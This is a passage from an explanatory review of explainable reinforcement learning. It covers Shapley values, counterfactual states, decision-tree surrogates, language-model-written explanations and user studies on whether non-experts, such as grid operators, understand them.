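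$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\left(v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\right)$$

*F* is the set of all inputs, *C* is any group of inputs without *i*, and *v(C)* is the result when the system is given only the inputs in *C*. The last bracket is the change in the result when input *i* is added to *C*. The fraction weights the groups so that φ is the average of this change over every order in which the inputs could be added.

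Two inputs can be switched to their actual values in two orders. Here an "unknown" input takes its altered value, so the lead starts at −2.5. If the actual flow comes first, it raises the lead by 6, to 3.5, and the forecast then adds 0.5. If the actual forecast comes first, it adds 1.5 and the flow then adds 5. The averages are 5.5 for the flow and 1 for the forecast, which add up to 6.5. The forecast gets twice as much credit as before because it raises the lead more when the flow is low.

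Beechey and colleagues apply this to reinforcement learning. To explain why a system picks a certain action, they take the probability that it picks that action, subtract the probability if it knew nothing about the current state, and divide the difference among the inputs. They prove that only Shapley values divide it in a way that meets four fairness conditions. For example, the shares must add up to the total, and an input that never affects the probability must get nothing.

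Shapley values are hard to compute exactly because the number of groups of inputs doubles with every additional input. A state with 38 inputs has about 275 billion groups, and a national grid has far more than 38 inputs. In practice the values are therefore estimates, and *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses how to find good ones.

### The nearest situation with a different recommendation

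An operator can't tell from an importance score how much the situation would have to change for the system to recommend something else. Suppose the line is at 95% of its limit, the lower flow in the table is 75%, and the recommended action's lead over redispatching falls steadily as the flow drops from 95% to 75%. The lead then reaches zero at 79%. "Below 79%, the system would recommend redispatching" is a counterfactual explanation, and the operator can compare it with what she knows about the line.

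When the input is an image, such a statement has to be a picture. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) define a *counterfactual state* as a minimally changed state in which the policy chooses a different action. They use several neural networks to generate such states for video games. An encoder compresses the current image into a short description and is trained to leave out whatever would reveal the policy's action. A generator then redraws the image from this description and a set of action probabilities. When the researchers shift the probabilities towards another action, the generator has to change the image to fit that action, for example by removing an enemy.

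In a test of the pictures, 60 people who were not experts in machine learning watched two programs play Space Invaders and had to decide which one had a malfunction. One program couldn't see its own ship, but it scored about as well as the other. After the videos alone, 57% of one group picked the right program. After 20 explanations, 90% did, and 60% could also name the flaw, which nobody in the group had done before the explanations. The clue was that the ship never moved in the flawed program's counterfactual pictures.

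The other group saw real images instead. From 25 million recorded frames, the researchers selected those in which the program had acted differently and showed the one closest to the current frame. This group went from 63% to 47%, although a change of that size could be due to chance. The retrieved frames often differed from the current one in many irrelevant ways.

This is one of the more encouraging results for people without technical training, since they found a real defect that they couldn't see in the program's behaviour. Their task was easier than an operator's, though, because they knew that one of the two programs was faulty, chose the flaw from a list of four objects, and saw a chart of their own earlier answers before deciding. Olson and colleagues intended the method for testing a system before people start to use it, and it probably fits best there.

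### Episodes from training

An engineer might defend a decision by recalling an evening when the same line was just as heavily loaded. A system can search its training records for a similar case, but similarity doesn't prove that the case had any influence on the policy. Deshmukh and colleagues proposed a stricter test in 2023, which *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024) tried to reproduce. It works on *trajectories*, which are recorded sequences of states, actions and rewards:

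1. Convert each trajectory into a list of numbers, so that similar trajectories have similar numbers.
2. Sort the trajectories into groups.
3. Leave out one group, train a new policy on the rest, and repeat this for every group.
4. Check which of the new policies recommends something different in the current state. The group missing from its training gets the credit, and the person sees episodes from that group.

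The episodes let an operator apply knowledge the system lacks. If they all predate a new transformer, for example, she has reason to doubt the advice.

However, if two groups of training data had the same effect on the system, leaving out either one changes nothing, so the recommendation is attributed to neither. The retrained policies are also only substitutes for the original. *TREX* (2026), which develops trajectory explanations for systems with several objectives, describes them as smaller than the original, so leaving out data may affect them differently.

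Later work has tried to make the method more precise. Because a long trajectory can contain several different behaviours, *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) traces actions to shorter segments instead. Many of these methods assume a fixed set of records. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) extends the idea to systems that collect new data as they learn, where the current policy affects what data they collect next.

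### From an action to its consequences

None of these methods explains why a low line flow should favour redispatching. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with a diagram of causes and effects. Each node is a state variable, each arrow is an influence that a particular action has, and the chains of arrows end at the variables that bring rewards. People draw the arrows, and the system learns from its recorded experience how strong each influence is.

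The method answers "why this action?" by following the chain from the action to the reward and reporting the first and last links. For the substation, the answer might be that switching lowers the flow on the line, and the goal is to have fewer overloads. It answers "why not that action?" by also finding the values that would have made the other action best and reporting how they differ from the actual values. In the strategy game StarCraft II, a program built a supply depot instead of barracks because it had one depot, and barracks would have made sense with three.

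The researchers tested this on 120 people recruited online, in four groups of 30. Everyone watched five clips of the game, with or without explanations, and then predicted the program's next action in eight new clips. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned 0:

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal chain | 10.90 |
| Causal chain with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
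| Variables the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The basic causal chain did significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and than the list of variables (p = 0.034), but the more detailed version did not. The difference in correct predictions was useful but modest, about 5.5 out of 8 against 4.2. The explanations had no significant effect on trust.

The causal diagram is also a separate model that the policy never uses. Madumal and colleagues found that it predicted the policy's actions with about 95% accuracy in StarCraft but only about 57% for a simulated walking robot. A causal chain can therefore describe the game correctly without being the reason for the action. In a control room, the chain would give good grounds for switching the substation even if the policy had reacted to something irrelevant.

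People now have less need to draw the diagram by hand. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) describes a system that learns the arrows, as long as someone has already divided the environment into variables. Power grids usually meet this condition because their readings already have names.

### Testing the stories behind saliency maps

A map that highlights part of a screen can lead people to explain why that part matters. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 such claims in 11 research papers. Only three of the claims had further experimental evidence. They then tested three such claims by rearranging the on-screen objects in versions of video games that allowed it.

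In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A popular claim was that trained programs learn to aim for a gap in the wall, and the saliency map did highlight the gap. If so, the highlight should have followed the gap when the researchers moved the gap sideways. Instead, the highlight became weaker on the left and stronger on the right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern.

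In Amidar, a maze game, the map highlighted the on-screen score, which suggested that the program used it as a guide. The researchers froze the score, reset it, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down. The program then played worse, to varying degrees, so it did depend on the score in some way, but the highlight hardly changed even when the program played badly.

Measurements over 1,000 frames did not support the last claim, that the program in Amidar paid more attention to enemies when they came close. This had seemed obvious from watching the maps, but the measurements showed no substantial relationship between an enemy's distance and its highlight, and moving the enemies made almost no difference.

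These experiments cast more doubt on the interpretations than on the maps. A map can correctly identify the pixels that affect the output even if the network hasn't learned anything like the concept of a gap. Control-room inputs already have names, which removes some of the guesswork, but an operator who sees a highlighted line may still invent a reason why it was highlighted.

Puri and colleagues had three strong chess players mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and SARFA's saliency maps matched their choices better than earlier methods did. This test measures agreement with good players, not whether a map shows what the program relied on. If a program found the right move for a bad reason, an accurate map would do poorly.

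### Inputs that depend on each other

Atrey and colleagues also object to how these maps are made. A typical method blurs or covers part of the image, which produces a picture that the game could never display. The network was not trained on such pictures, so its response to them may not mean much.

The same objection applies to the substation table. The flow on a line follows from the loads, the power stations and the way the lines connect. Lowering the flow while leaving everything else unchanged creates a physically impossible state, so the lead of −1 could be an arbitrary output. A safer test would change a cause, such as the demand in a nearby town, recalculate the whole grid and give the system the complete new state. But many readings then change at once, and the result shows the importance of the town's demand rather than of the flow reading.

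Shapley values have the same difficulty, because the method has to fill in the unknown inputs. Beechey and colleagues compare two ways of doing so:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(C)=\mathbb{E}\left[\pi(s_C,S_{\bar C},a)\right]$$

$$v_{\text{conditional}}(C)=\mathbb{E}\left[\pi(S,a)\mid S_C=s_C\right]$$

The *marginal* version keeps the known inputs and takes the unknown ones from other states, whether or not the resulting combination can occur. The *conditional* version averages only over states that match the known inputs, so it uses only real combinations.

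The conditional version also has a drawback, because it can credit information the system ignores. In the road-sign example, each sign gives a direction and a distance. On that route, a sign that reads 10 miles always points right and a sign that reads 2 miles always points left, so either the direction or the distance is enough to predict the turn. The conditional version gives each half the credit, even if the car ignores distances. If two meters measure the same line and the system uses only one, an operator could reject good advice because the unused meter is broken. The marginal version would correctly give the unused meter no credit.

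Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional version, partly because neural networks tend to use every input at least a little. They add that people must understand the assumption to interpret the values correctly, which is hard for an operator to do during an alarm.

Counterfactual states can be impossible too. In a submarine game, Olson and colleagues' generator drew two submarines, although the player has only one. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) compared this kind of generator with three methods that search only states the system can reach. They used a simulation of five bike-sharing stations, where a program decides how many bikes to move between them. A state counted as plausible if it broke none of three rules, one of which was that a station can't hold more bikes than it has room for. Of the generator's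 states, 82% were plausible, compared with 100% for the search methods.

The search methods are much slower than the generator, which produced an explanation in under a millisecond after about 16 hours of training. They took between 35 seconds and just over three minutes per explanation, which may be fine for reviewing a decision afterwards but is slow for an operator responding to an alarm. One search method looks for changes in the past that would have led to a different decision, and another looks for future developments that would lead to one. The second is probably more useful in a control room, because the operator could learn from it what to watch for after following the advice.

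### Sensitivity is not purpose

Even a perfectly accurate importance score shows only what the recommendation is sensitive to, not what the system is optimizing for. For example, one system might be rewarded for preventing overloads and another, by a designer's mistake, for keeping the flow on one line low. Both might recommend switching the substation, and the importance scores would highlight the same line for both, even though the operator should be much more suspicious of the second system.

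The scores also don't show how much a decision affects the expected reward. Suppose the car in the road-sign example turns at random whenever it can't see the arrow. The arrow then gets the same credit at both junctions, even though either turn will do at the first, while a wrong turn at the second takes the car off the map and seeing the arrow there raises the expected reward from 4 to 9.

Combining perturbation with reward decomposition recovers some of this. The designers can recompute each reward bar for the lower line flow, not just the totals. Suppose switching's advantage on overloads falls from +3 to −1 and its advantage on cost falls from +5 to +4, while the other bars stay the same. Overloads then account for 4 of the total fall of 5, and cost for 1. The operator learns that the line flow mattered mainly because of overloads, which she could not have learned from the highlight or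 the original bars. But with hundreds of readings and four types of reward, there would be far too many numbers to display.

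## Can a neural network's decision be put into rules or words that a non-specialist can follow?

An operator can't read hundreds of importance scores during an alarm. She would rather have a short rule, such as "switch the substation when the line is above 80%", or a few sentences in plain English. To get a rule, researchers train a *surrogate model*, a simpler model that imitates the network and that people can read. To get sentences, they give the importance scores to a language model and ask it to write an explanation.

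### Why a network has no list of reasons

The policy in *XRL-LLM* (2026) is small enough to describe completely. It controls the voltage on a simulated power network with 33 connection points, called buses. The state is 37 numbers: the voltage at each bus and the settings of four devices. There are nine possible actions, such as switching on a capacitor bank, which raises the voltage nearby. The policy calculates a score for each action in three steps:

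$$h_1=\tanh(W_1s+b_1),\qquad h_2=\tanh(W_2h_1+b_2),\qquad z=W_3h_2+b_3$$

In the first step, the network multiplies each of the 37 numbers by a weight, adds the results and a constant together, and passes the sum through tanh, a function that flattens large values. It does this 64 times with different weights. The second step does the same with those 64 results, and the third produces the nine scores.

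The calculation uses about 7,200 weights and constants, which is very few for a neural network. Yet every voltage affects all 64 results of the first step, and through them every score. Because of the flattening, the effect of one voltage also depends on the others. The network has no separate entry for "bus 17 is too low, so switch on the capacitor". The designers could print the whole calculation as a complete and exact account of the decision, but no operator could use it, and any version short enough to read would have to leave most of it out.

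A short rule can describe a network's decisions well if they almost always match it, but it is hard to know where the exceptions are.

### A rule that agrees 95 times out of 100

Suppose the designers record 100 states from a control room and fit a surrogate with three rules:

1. If no line is above 80% of its limit, wait.
2. If a line is above 80% and demand is falling, wait.
3. If a line is above 80% and demand is rising, switch the substation.

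| Situation | States | Network | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No line above 80% | 80 | wait | wait |
| Line above 80%, demand falling | 8 | wait | wait |
| Line above 80%, demand rising | 7 | switch | switch |
| Same, with another line out for repair | 5 | redispatch | switch |

The surrogate agrees with the network in 95 of the 100 states. All five disagreements are among the 20 states where a line is loaded above 80%, and the operator hardly needs an explanation when no line is heavily loaded. These five are the states in which another line is out for repair and switching would overload the remaining lines.

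An operator who learned these rules in training might reject the advice to redispatch as a mistake. It would be more dangerous if a defect made the network recommend waiting in those five states. The designers could end up with the same three rules and the same 95% agreement, and nobody who read the rules would discover the defect.

A fourth rule would fix this example, but a real grid has many such exceptions, and each would need another rule. If the list is limited to three rules, it matters which exceptions they cover. Another set of rules could call for a switch whenever a line is above 80%, whether or not demand is rising, except during a repair, when it would call for redispatch. This set matches the network's decision in only 92 states. But if a needless switch loses 2 points and a switch during a repair loses 100, its eight errors lose 16 points in total, while the first set's five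 errors lose 500.

The display could compare the surrogate with the network before showing a rule, and warn the operator when the two disagree. This would catch all five errors here, but would miss a case in which both recommend switching and the network does so because of a faulty meter that the rules do not include.

### Extracting a decision tree

Researchers usually arrange such rules as a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, a widely used method for extracting a tree from a trained network:

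1. Run the network and record the states it reaches.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take.
3. Draw a training set from the records, choosing a state more often if a wrong action there would be costly.
4. Fit a decision tree to this training set.
5. Run the tree instead of the network, add the states it reaches to the records, and repeat from step 2.
6. After the last round, keep the tree that performs best.

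Step 5 is necessary because a tree that makes one mistake can end up in states that the network would have avoided, and it has to learn what to do there. In step 3, the weight of a state is the difference between the value of the network's own choice, V, and the value of the worst action:

$$\tilde{\ell}(s)=V(s)-\min_{a}Q(s,a)$$

Suppose that, in the example, this difference is 100 in the five states with a line out for repair and 2 in the other 95. Those five have a combined weight of 500 out of 690, so they make up about 72% of the training set instead of 5%, and the tree is much less likely to miss them. But the weights come from the network's own Q-values, so if the network underestimates a danger, the tree will probably miss it too.

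Bastani and colleagues also prove that how often a policy agrees with the best policy can be a misleading measure of its performance. They construct a problem in which one policy differs from the best policy in only a small share of steps but earns no reward, while another differs far more often but earns almost the maximum reward.

VIPER's trees matched the networks' performance on three small control problems, including a version of the video game Pong in which the state was the positions of the ball and paddles instead of the screen image. The trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes (questions and end points), about a tenth as many as an older method needed. A person couldn't take in a tree of that size, but Bastani and colleagues intended the trees for a computer to check. In a simplified version of Pong, their checking program found a case in which the tree would lose, and they fixed the problem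 by making the paddle slightly longer.

To understand a single recommendation, the operator only needs to read one path through the tree. In an evenly balanced tree with 1,000 nodes, that path has about nine questions, which is manageable. Such a tree could therefore explain individual recommendations even though it is much too large to give an overview of the policy.

### ReShap and its test with 50 people

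Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, use a simpler method. They run the trained network for 1,000 episodes, record each state and the action the network took, and fit a decision tree to all of these pairs. They also calculate Shapley values, but only to show which inputs matter. Unlike VIPER, the method doesn't give extra weight to states where mistakes matter most or run the tree to see which new states it reaches.

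Whether people can understand the result depends on the inputs. In a simulated moon landing, the eight inputs are physical quantities such as speed and angle. One path through the tree amounts to "if the craft is falling faster than 0.1 and its rate of rotation is at most 0.02, fire the main engine". Most people could follow this and see roughly why it makes sense. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the network first condenses the screen into 16 numbers that have no names. One path reads "feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08, so take action 7". People can follow this rule just as easily, but they can't tell from it whether a ghost is nearby.

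In the human test, which used Ms. Pac-Man, fifty participants saw a decision tree and four game states, and worked out which action the tree would produce for each state. In the second question, for example, feature 2 was 6,187.522, feature 4 was 765.015 and feature 12 was 6,892.513.

These questions fit the tree in an earlier version of the work, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2025), not the tree in the paper, which starts with feature 13. The researchers fitted the earlier tree to just 36 selected points. It tests whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, then whether feature 4 is at most 2,304.729, and then whether feature 2 is at most 6,694.608. All three answers are yes, so the correct response is action 7, which a participant could work out without ever having heard of the game.

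The appendix to *ReShap* charts the participants' answers, response times and trust ratings but does not give an overall accuracy. No comparison group worked without the tree, and in the earlier version all 30 participants had prior training in reinforcement learning. The test is therefore very weak evidence about lay operators. Even a perfect score would show only that people can follow a flow chart, because participants did not have to predict what the network would do or judge whether its action was good.

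Qian and colleagues also cut the printed trees to three levels so that people could read them, but the reported scores are for the full trees. In Ms. Pac-Man, the full trees almost exactly matched the scores of two of the networks. The third network only ever took one action, so copying it was trivial. In the moon landing, the full trees scored 82%, 55% and 46% as much as three different networks.

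The 46% case also shows that agreement with the network proves little. That tree chose the same action as the network in 78% of states. Logistic regression, which scores each action with a weighted sum of the inputs, agreed in only 73% but earned nearly twice the network's score. The network was one of the weaker ones, so it may not have been difficult to beat, but a surrogate that scores nearly twice as high as the network is a poor explanation of what the network does.

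### Turning importance scores into sentences

*XRL-LLM* first estimates a Shapley value for each of the policy's 37 inputs and selects the three largest. It then gives these to a language model, GPT-4o-mini, along with the voltages, the recommended action and background on the network's layout, what each device does and the permitted voltage range. The model is instructed to assess the situation, justify the action, describe its expected effect and advise on what to monitor.

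The researchers compared this text with two simpler displays in 30 scenarios. One was a list of the three importance scores. The other was a template that inserts the readings into fixed sentences, for example that the main factor is the voltage at bus 17, which is below the limit. Each explanation received scores from 1 to 5:

| | List of scores | Template | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2.82 | 3.32 | 4.12 |
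| Actionability | 1.64 | 2.35 | 4.29 |
| Completeness | 2.24 | 2.83 | 4.17 |
| Conciseness | 3.15 | 3.86 | 3.96 |
| Overall | 2.46 | 3.09 | 4.13 |

The language model's text scored clearly higher than the template's on every criterion except conciseness, where the difference was not statistically significant. However, no human rated these explanations. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, which the paper's method section also names as the writer (its later experiments name GPT-4 instead). The judge didn't know which method had produced each text, but a model that misunderstands how a device works is likely to make the same mistake as a writer and as a judge.

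The researchers justify this kind of rating by citing earlier work in which an automated judge's scores for text summaries had a correlation of 0.514 with human scores. That is only moderate agreement, and we can't infer from it how well such a judge can assess claims about a power grid.

The template scored only 3.32 for accuracy, even though it does little more than copy correct readings into a sentence. This is probably because the judge's instructions counted the description of physical relationships as part of accuracy, and the template hardly describes any. None of the four criteria measures whether the text matches what the policy calculated.

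### What the faithfulness score measures

A separate test produced the paper's figure of 0.81 for "causal faithfulness". For each of the three inputs ranked most important, the researchers changed the electricity demand at the corresponding bus in a simulator so that its voltage moved towards the normal value. They then recalculated the whole grid, which avoids physically impossible states, and checked whether the policy chose a different action.

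The action changed in 66% of these tests overall, 52% under light loading and 81% under critical loading, where demand was up to 1.35 times the normal level. In another experiment in the same paper, the figure for critical loading was 74%. Other voltages changed as well, so a different action doesn't prove that the highlighted voltage was responsible.

More importantly, the test covers only the importance scores, so the result would still be 0.81 if the language model added a false claim to every explanation.

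### How fluent text can be wrong

One of the paper's examples of a good explanation attributes the low voltage at bus 17 to heavy load on a downstream branch and recommends the capacitor at bus 24 for local support. But the policy never receives the loads or a map of the grid. The language model supplied this reasoning from its background information. As with Madumal and colleagues' causal chains, the explanation could justify the action without describing how the policy chose it.

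The physics in this example is also doubtful. The paper describes bus 24 as downstream of bus 17, but in the standard layout of this test network, bus 24 is on a separate branch. An operator who knows the grid might notice the mistake, but a lay reader wouldn't, because the explanation reads just as smoothly with the mistake as without it.

*ReShap* contains a subtler error. Qian and colleagues used a language model to describe the tree's path to action 7 in Ms. Pac-Man. That path ended in a group of 76,141 recorded states, and the network had taken action 7 in 99.7% of them. According to the resulting text, the program identifies the situation as a "high-certainty scenario". But the 99.7% measures how well the tree grouped states in which the network took the same action. The figure would be the same if the network had only slightly preferred action 7 whenever it took that action.

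Both errors are possible because the language model has no access to the network's calculation. It receives an action, a few numbers and an instruction to justify the action, and it would receive the same instruction if the action were a blunder. The format in *XRL-LLM* does not include reasons against the recommendation, which an operator needs to reject it. A chart of reward bars does show the disadvantages.

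When the researchers gave the language model ten importance scores instead of three, its accuracy rating fell from 4.08 to 3.60, perhaps because its output included unsupported connections between inputs that hardly mattered. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes about the grid, but its explanations of the policy's decisions would still be guesses. A safer design would present the policy's inputs and scores in a template and label anything the language model adds as general background.

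### Using a readable policy from the start

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that organisations should make high-stakes decisions with models people can read, rather than explain unreadable models afterwards. If an explanation matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. Otherwise, it is sometimes wrong, and the user can't tell when. The organisation also has two models to check instead of one. In a control room, Rudin's approach would mean that the decision tree itself makes the recommendation, so the rule on the screen is the rule that produced the advice.

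A readable policy may perform worse. Rudin, who was mainly concerned with single predictions such as whether a person will commit another crime, argued that readable models are often just as accurate when the inputs have clear meanings. Reinforcement learning is harder because each action affects the next state, so small errors can accumulate. In the moon landing, one of ReShap's simplest surrogates made small errors at each step until the craft crashed.

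A poorly performing decision tree extracted from a network is weak evidence that no good small tree exists. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that an extracted tree performs poorly when no tree can imitate the network well. This problem comes from imitation, and researchers can instead train a tree directly on the reward. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance between size and performance.

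The other objection is that a tree can be too large to read. An operator who can follow only one path at a time may never notice that the tree has no question about lines out for repair. Even if she could read the whole tree, she wouldn't learn from it why its rules are good. She would still need the reward bars to understand that, and the designers could calculate them for a tree just as they do for a network.

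The evidence for Rudin's view is strongest where a policy has few named inputs. VIPER's trees lost no performance on its three small problems. In ReShap's moon-landing task, logistic regression kept 99% of the strongest network's score using 36 numbers. But its four weighted sums are harder for a lay person to follow than a tree, and the tree kept only 82%. These results come from games and simple simulations, so they don't show what would happen on a national grid with thousands of readings. Whether an 18% loss is acceptable also depends on how many more bad recommendations operators would catch with the tree, which neither study measured.

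## Do people without AI training understand these explanations?

Whether people without AI training seem to understand these explanations depends a lot on which task researchers use to test them. A person can read a chart correctly and still have the wrong idea of how a system makes its decisions. Researchers have mostly used simple games, which they can teach in a few minutes. Participants watch a trained program play, with or without explanations, and then describe its strategy, predict its next move, work out its goal or play alongside it.

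### Reward bars and saliency maps in a tank game

The most detailed experiment is by Anderson and colleagues (2019). They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom majored in computer science or had taken a course in AI. About half were engineering students, and 78% had played at least 10 hours of strategy games.

In their game, a program controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants, which contain friendly and enemy objects such as forts, cities and other tanks. At each decision the tank has to attack one of them. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points if it or a friendly object takes damage. When it destroys something, it moves to a new map with its remaining health.

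Participants were split into four groups, and all of them watched the same 14 decisions. The control group saw only the game and the score, while the other three groups also saw saliency maps, reward bars, or both. At each decision, participants predicted which object the tank would attack before they saw what it did and any explanation. An explanation could therefore improve their predictions only if they learned something from it that applied to later decisions.

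At the end, everyone described in their own words how the program made its decisions. The researchers gave 25 points for each of four basic ideas: the program acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and tends to choose large, healthy targets. They added a few points for subtler observations and took some off for mistakes.

People who saw both displays scored significantly higher than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). The published statistics imply an average gap of about 23 points, nearly the value of one of the four ideas. Neither display alone made a significant difference compared with the control group. However, the two groups with reward bars, taken together, scored significantly higher than everyone else (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was inconclusive (p = 0.086), so the bars may have contributed more.

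People also noticed different things depending on which display they saw. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the program maximises its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps.

### The fault that eight people noticed

The reward bars in this game included the false penalties that Sarsa can produce. They often showed heavy predicted losses from harming friends even when the tank was attacking an enemy, because the program had sometimes attacked friends at random in training.

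A rough calculation shows how large such an error can become. The program chose its targets at random 90% of the time at first and 10% of the time by the end of training. Suppose that hitting a friend costs 100 points and that three of the four objects on every map are friends. With 10% random choices, the tank hits a friend in 7.5% of its moves, which costs 7.5 points per move on average. The discount factor was 0.9, so if the game went on indefinitely, these future accidents would add up to:

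$$7.5\times(0.9+0.9^2+0.9^3+\dots)=67.5$$

The bar for friendly damage would therefore show about −67.5 even for an attack on an enemy, although the accidents stop when training ends.

An error like this can also affect what the program does. The longer the tank survives, the more accidents the program predicts, so it undervalues survival. The participant with the highest-scoring description worked this out from the displays and said the tank attacked the largest and healthiest base because it would take the most damage there, which would be better for its allies in the long run.

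Only eight of the 124 participants described the error, and all eight were among the 62 who had seen reward bars. This is good evidence that the bars can reveal a fault that is hard to see in the program's behaviour. But the other 54 people who saw the bars did not describe the error, even though they had up to eight minutes for most decisions.

### Why predictions hardly improved

A better description of the program didn't reliably lead to better predictions. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the experiment, reports that each of the four groups, including the control group, was the most accurate at predicting some decisions. No group improved over time.

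At the tenth decision, the tank attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar ones. Everyone who had seen only reward bars predicted this choice incorrectly. It probably depended on the tank's own health, which the saliency maps could show but the bars could not. People with both displays did best, but even they did no better than the 25% accuracy expected from random guessing.

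At three other decisions, people with both displays were the least accurate and the control group was the most accurate. At one of these, a person in the control group correctly predicted that the tank would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A person with both displays reasoned that the tank attacks enemies with more health. This is generally true and earned points in the written descriptions, but it was wrong here.

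The amount of information was also a problem. With four possible targets and six reward types, there were 24 bars on the screen, each with five saliency maps. People who had both bars and maps ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. At every decision, they also took more extra time than the sum of the extra time for bars alone and for maps alone. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because they had more maps available than the maps-only group.

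People with reward bars reported significantly higher mental demand than people with only saliency maps. The bars may also have distracted them from the game. People who saw only bars referred to the current state of the game in an average of 9.1 of their 14 predictions, compared with 11.6 in the control group. They often tried to guess how the next bars would look instead. This would be a bad habit in a control room, where an operator may catch an error because she has information about the situation that the system lacks.

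The bars did help on the three maps with an enemy tank, where the two groups with bars predicted the program's choices better than the two without. When an enemy tank threatened a friendly city, most people expected the program to attack that tank, and at one such decision 77% of all participants were wrong. The program attacked enemy tanks only when there was no other enemy, probably because none of its six reward types covered them.

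### Which goal is the program pursuing?

An operator who can see a recommendation doesn't need to predict it. She may have more use for knowing what the system is trying to achieve, and Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether explanations help with this. They trained four programs to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward:

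- 1 point for each dot eaten
- 1 point for each energy pill or ghost eaten
- 0.5 points for each step survived
- −0.5 points for each step survived, so that the best strategy was to lose a life quickly

The researchers then recruited 100 people online, showed them a game state with an explanation of a program's decision, and asked which goal the program was pursuing. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

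| Explanation | Correct answers | Answers people were confident about | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar training episode | 53.0% | 68% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards for the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 55% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 3.23 |

People did clearly better than guessing for all four goals only when they saw the video. It worked best for the program that hunted pills and ghosts (69.3%) and worst for the one that ate dots (40.5%), which people often mistook for the hunter. The researchers did not compare the video with an ordinary recording of the program, so its advantage may have come from watching the program play for a while rather than from seeing a training episode that resembled the current state.

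With the chart of expected rewards, a form of temporal reward decomposition, people did well at identifying only one goal. Their accuracy was 50.5% for the program that tried to lose a life and averaged about 30% for the other three. Only that program had negative rewards, so the minus sign was enough to identify it. To tell the others apart, people had to remember how each reward worked and compare it with the size and timing of the predicted points. For example, the survival program would earn a steady half point per step, while the dot-eating program would earn a whole point whenever it reached a dot.

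Even with the minus sign to help them, people missed the negative goal about half the time, so many of them probably did not understand the chart. In a control room, the sign might not help at all. In the substation example, every reward type is a penalty, so the operator would have to compare sizes and timing, which is harder.

The description of the next action seemed to work for the survival goal, at 46.5%. But people given this explanation chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers, although it was correct for only 100 of the 400. Towers and colleagues suggest that people may prefer to believe a program is trying to stay alive.

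When people saw saliency maps generated by SARFA, their most common answer was wrong for every goal. They most often thought the program trying to lose a life was trying to get dots. SARFA's highlights had helped skilled chess players find good moves, but highlighting an important piece does not explain what the program gains from it.

The study asked only four questions per explanation, several participants found the survey or the explanations confusing, and there were no attention checks after the introduction. Careless answers can't explain all the low scores, though, because the same people did much better with the videos.

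### When the bars nearly give the answer away

Reward bars looked more promising in an earlier test of a similar skill. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked people to work out a program's priorities, for instance whether a simulated car gave more weight to speed or to staying in the right-hand lane. They ran one study with 127 people on the driving game and another with 159 on Pac-Man.

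The researchers also tested behaviour summaries made up of a few moments from the game. One version used important moments, with large gaps between Q-values, and the other used randomly chosen ones. Half the groups saw these moments as short videos, and the other half saw still images with reward bars.

People who saw the bars did significantly better in both games. Showing important moments instead of random ones helped only in Pac-Man, and only when people had no bars. Overall, people did no better with bars and important moments than with bars and random moments.

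Showing important moments with the bars, rather than random ones, may have helped when two priorities were close together. One car earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw bars and important moments were right about this car 55% of the time, compared with 44% for those who saw bars and random moments and 26% or less for those who saw only videos. The difference between 55% and 44% could easily be due to chance.

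These results probably overstate how well reward bars would work in practice. A person asked which reward matters most can often just look for the tallest bar, and Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well. In Pac-Man, the researchers also relied partly on the programs' Q-values, which the bars display, to decide which answers were correct.

The programs also learned with the hybrid reward architecture, the method that produced misleading bars in the tests by Juozapaitis and colleagues. The participants' scores are good evidence that lay people can read reward bars, but the bars could have been wrong without anyone noticing.

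### Explanations while playing together

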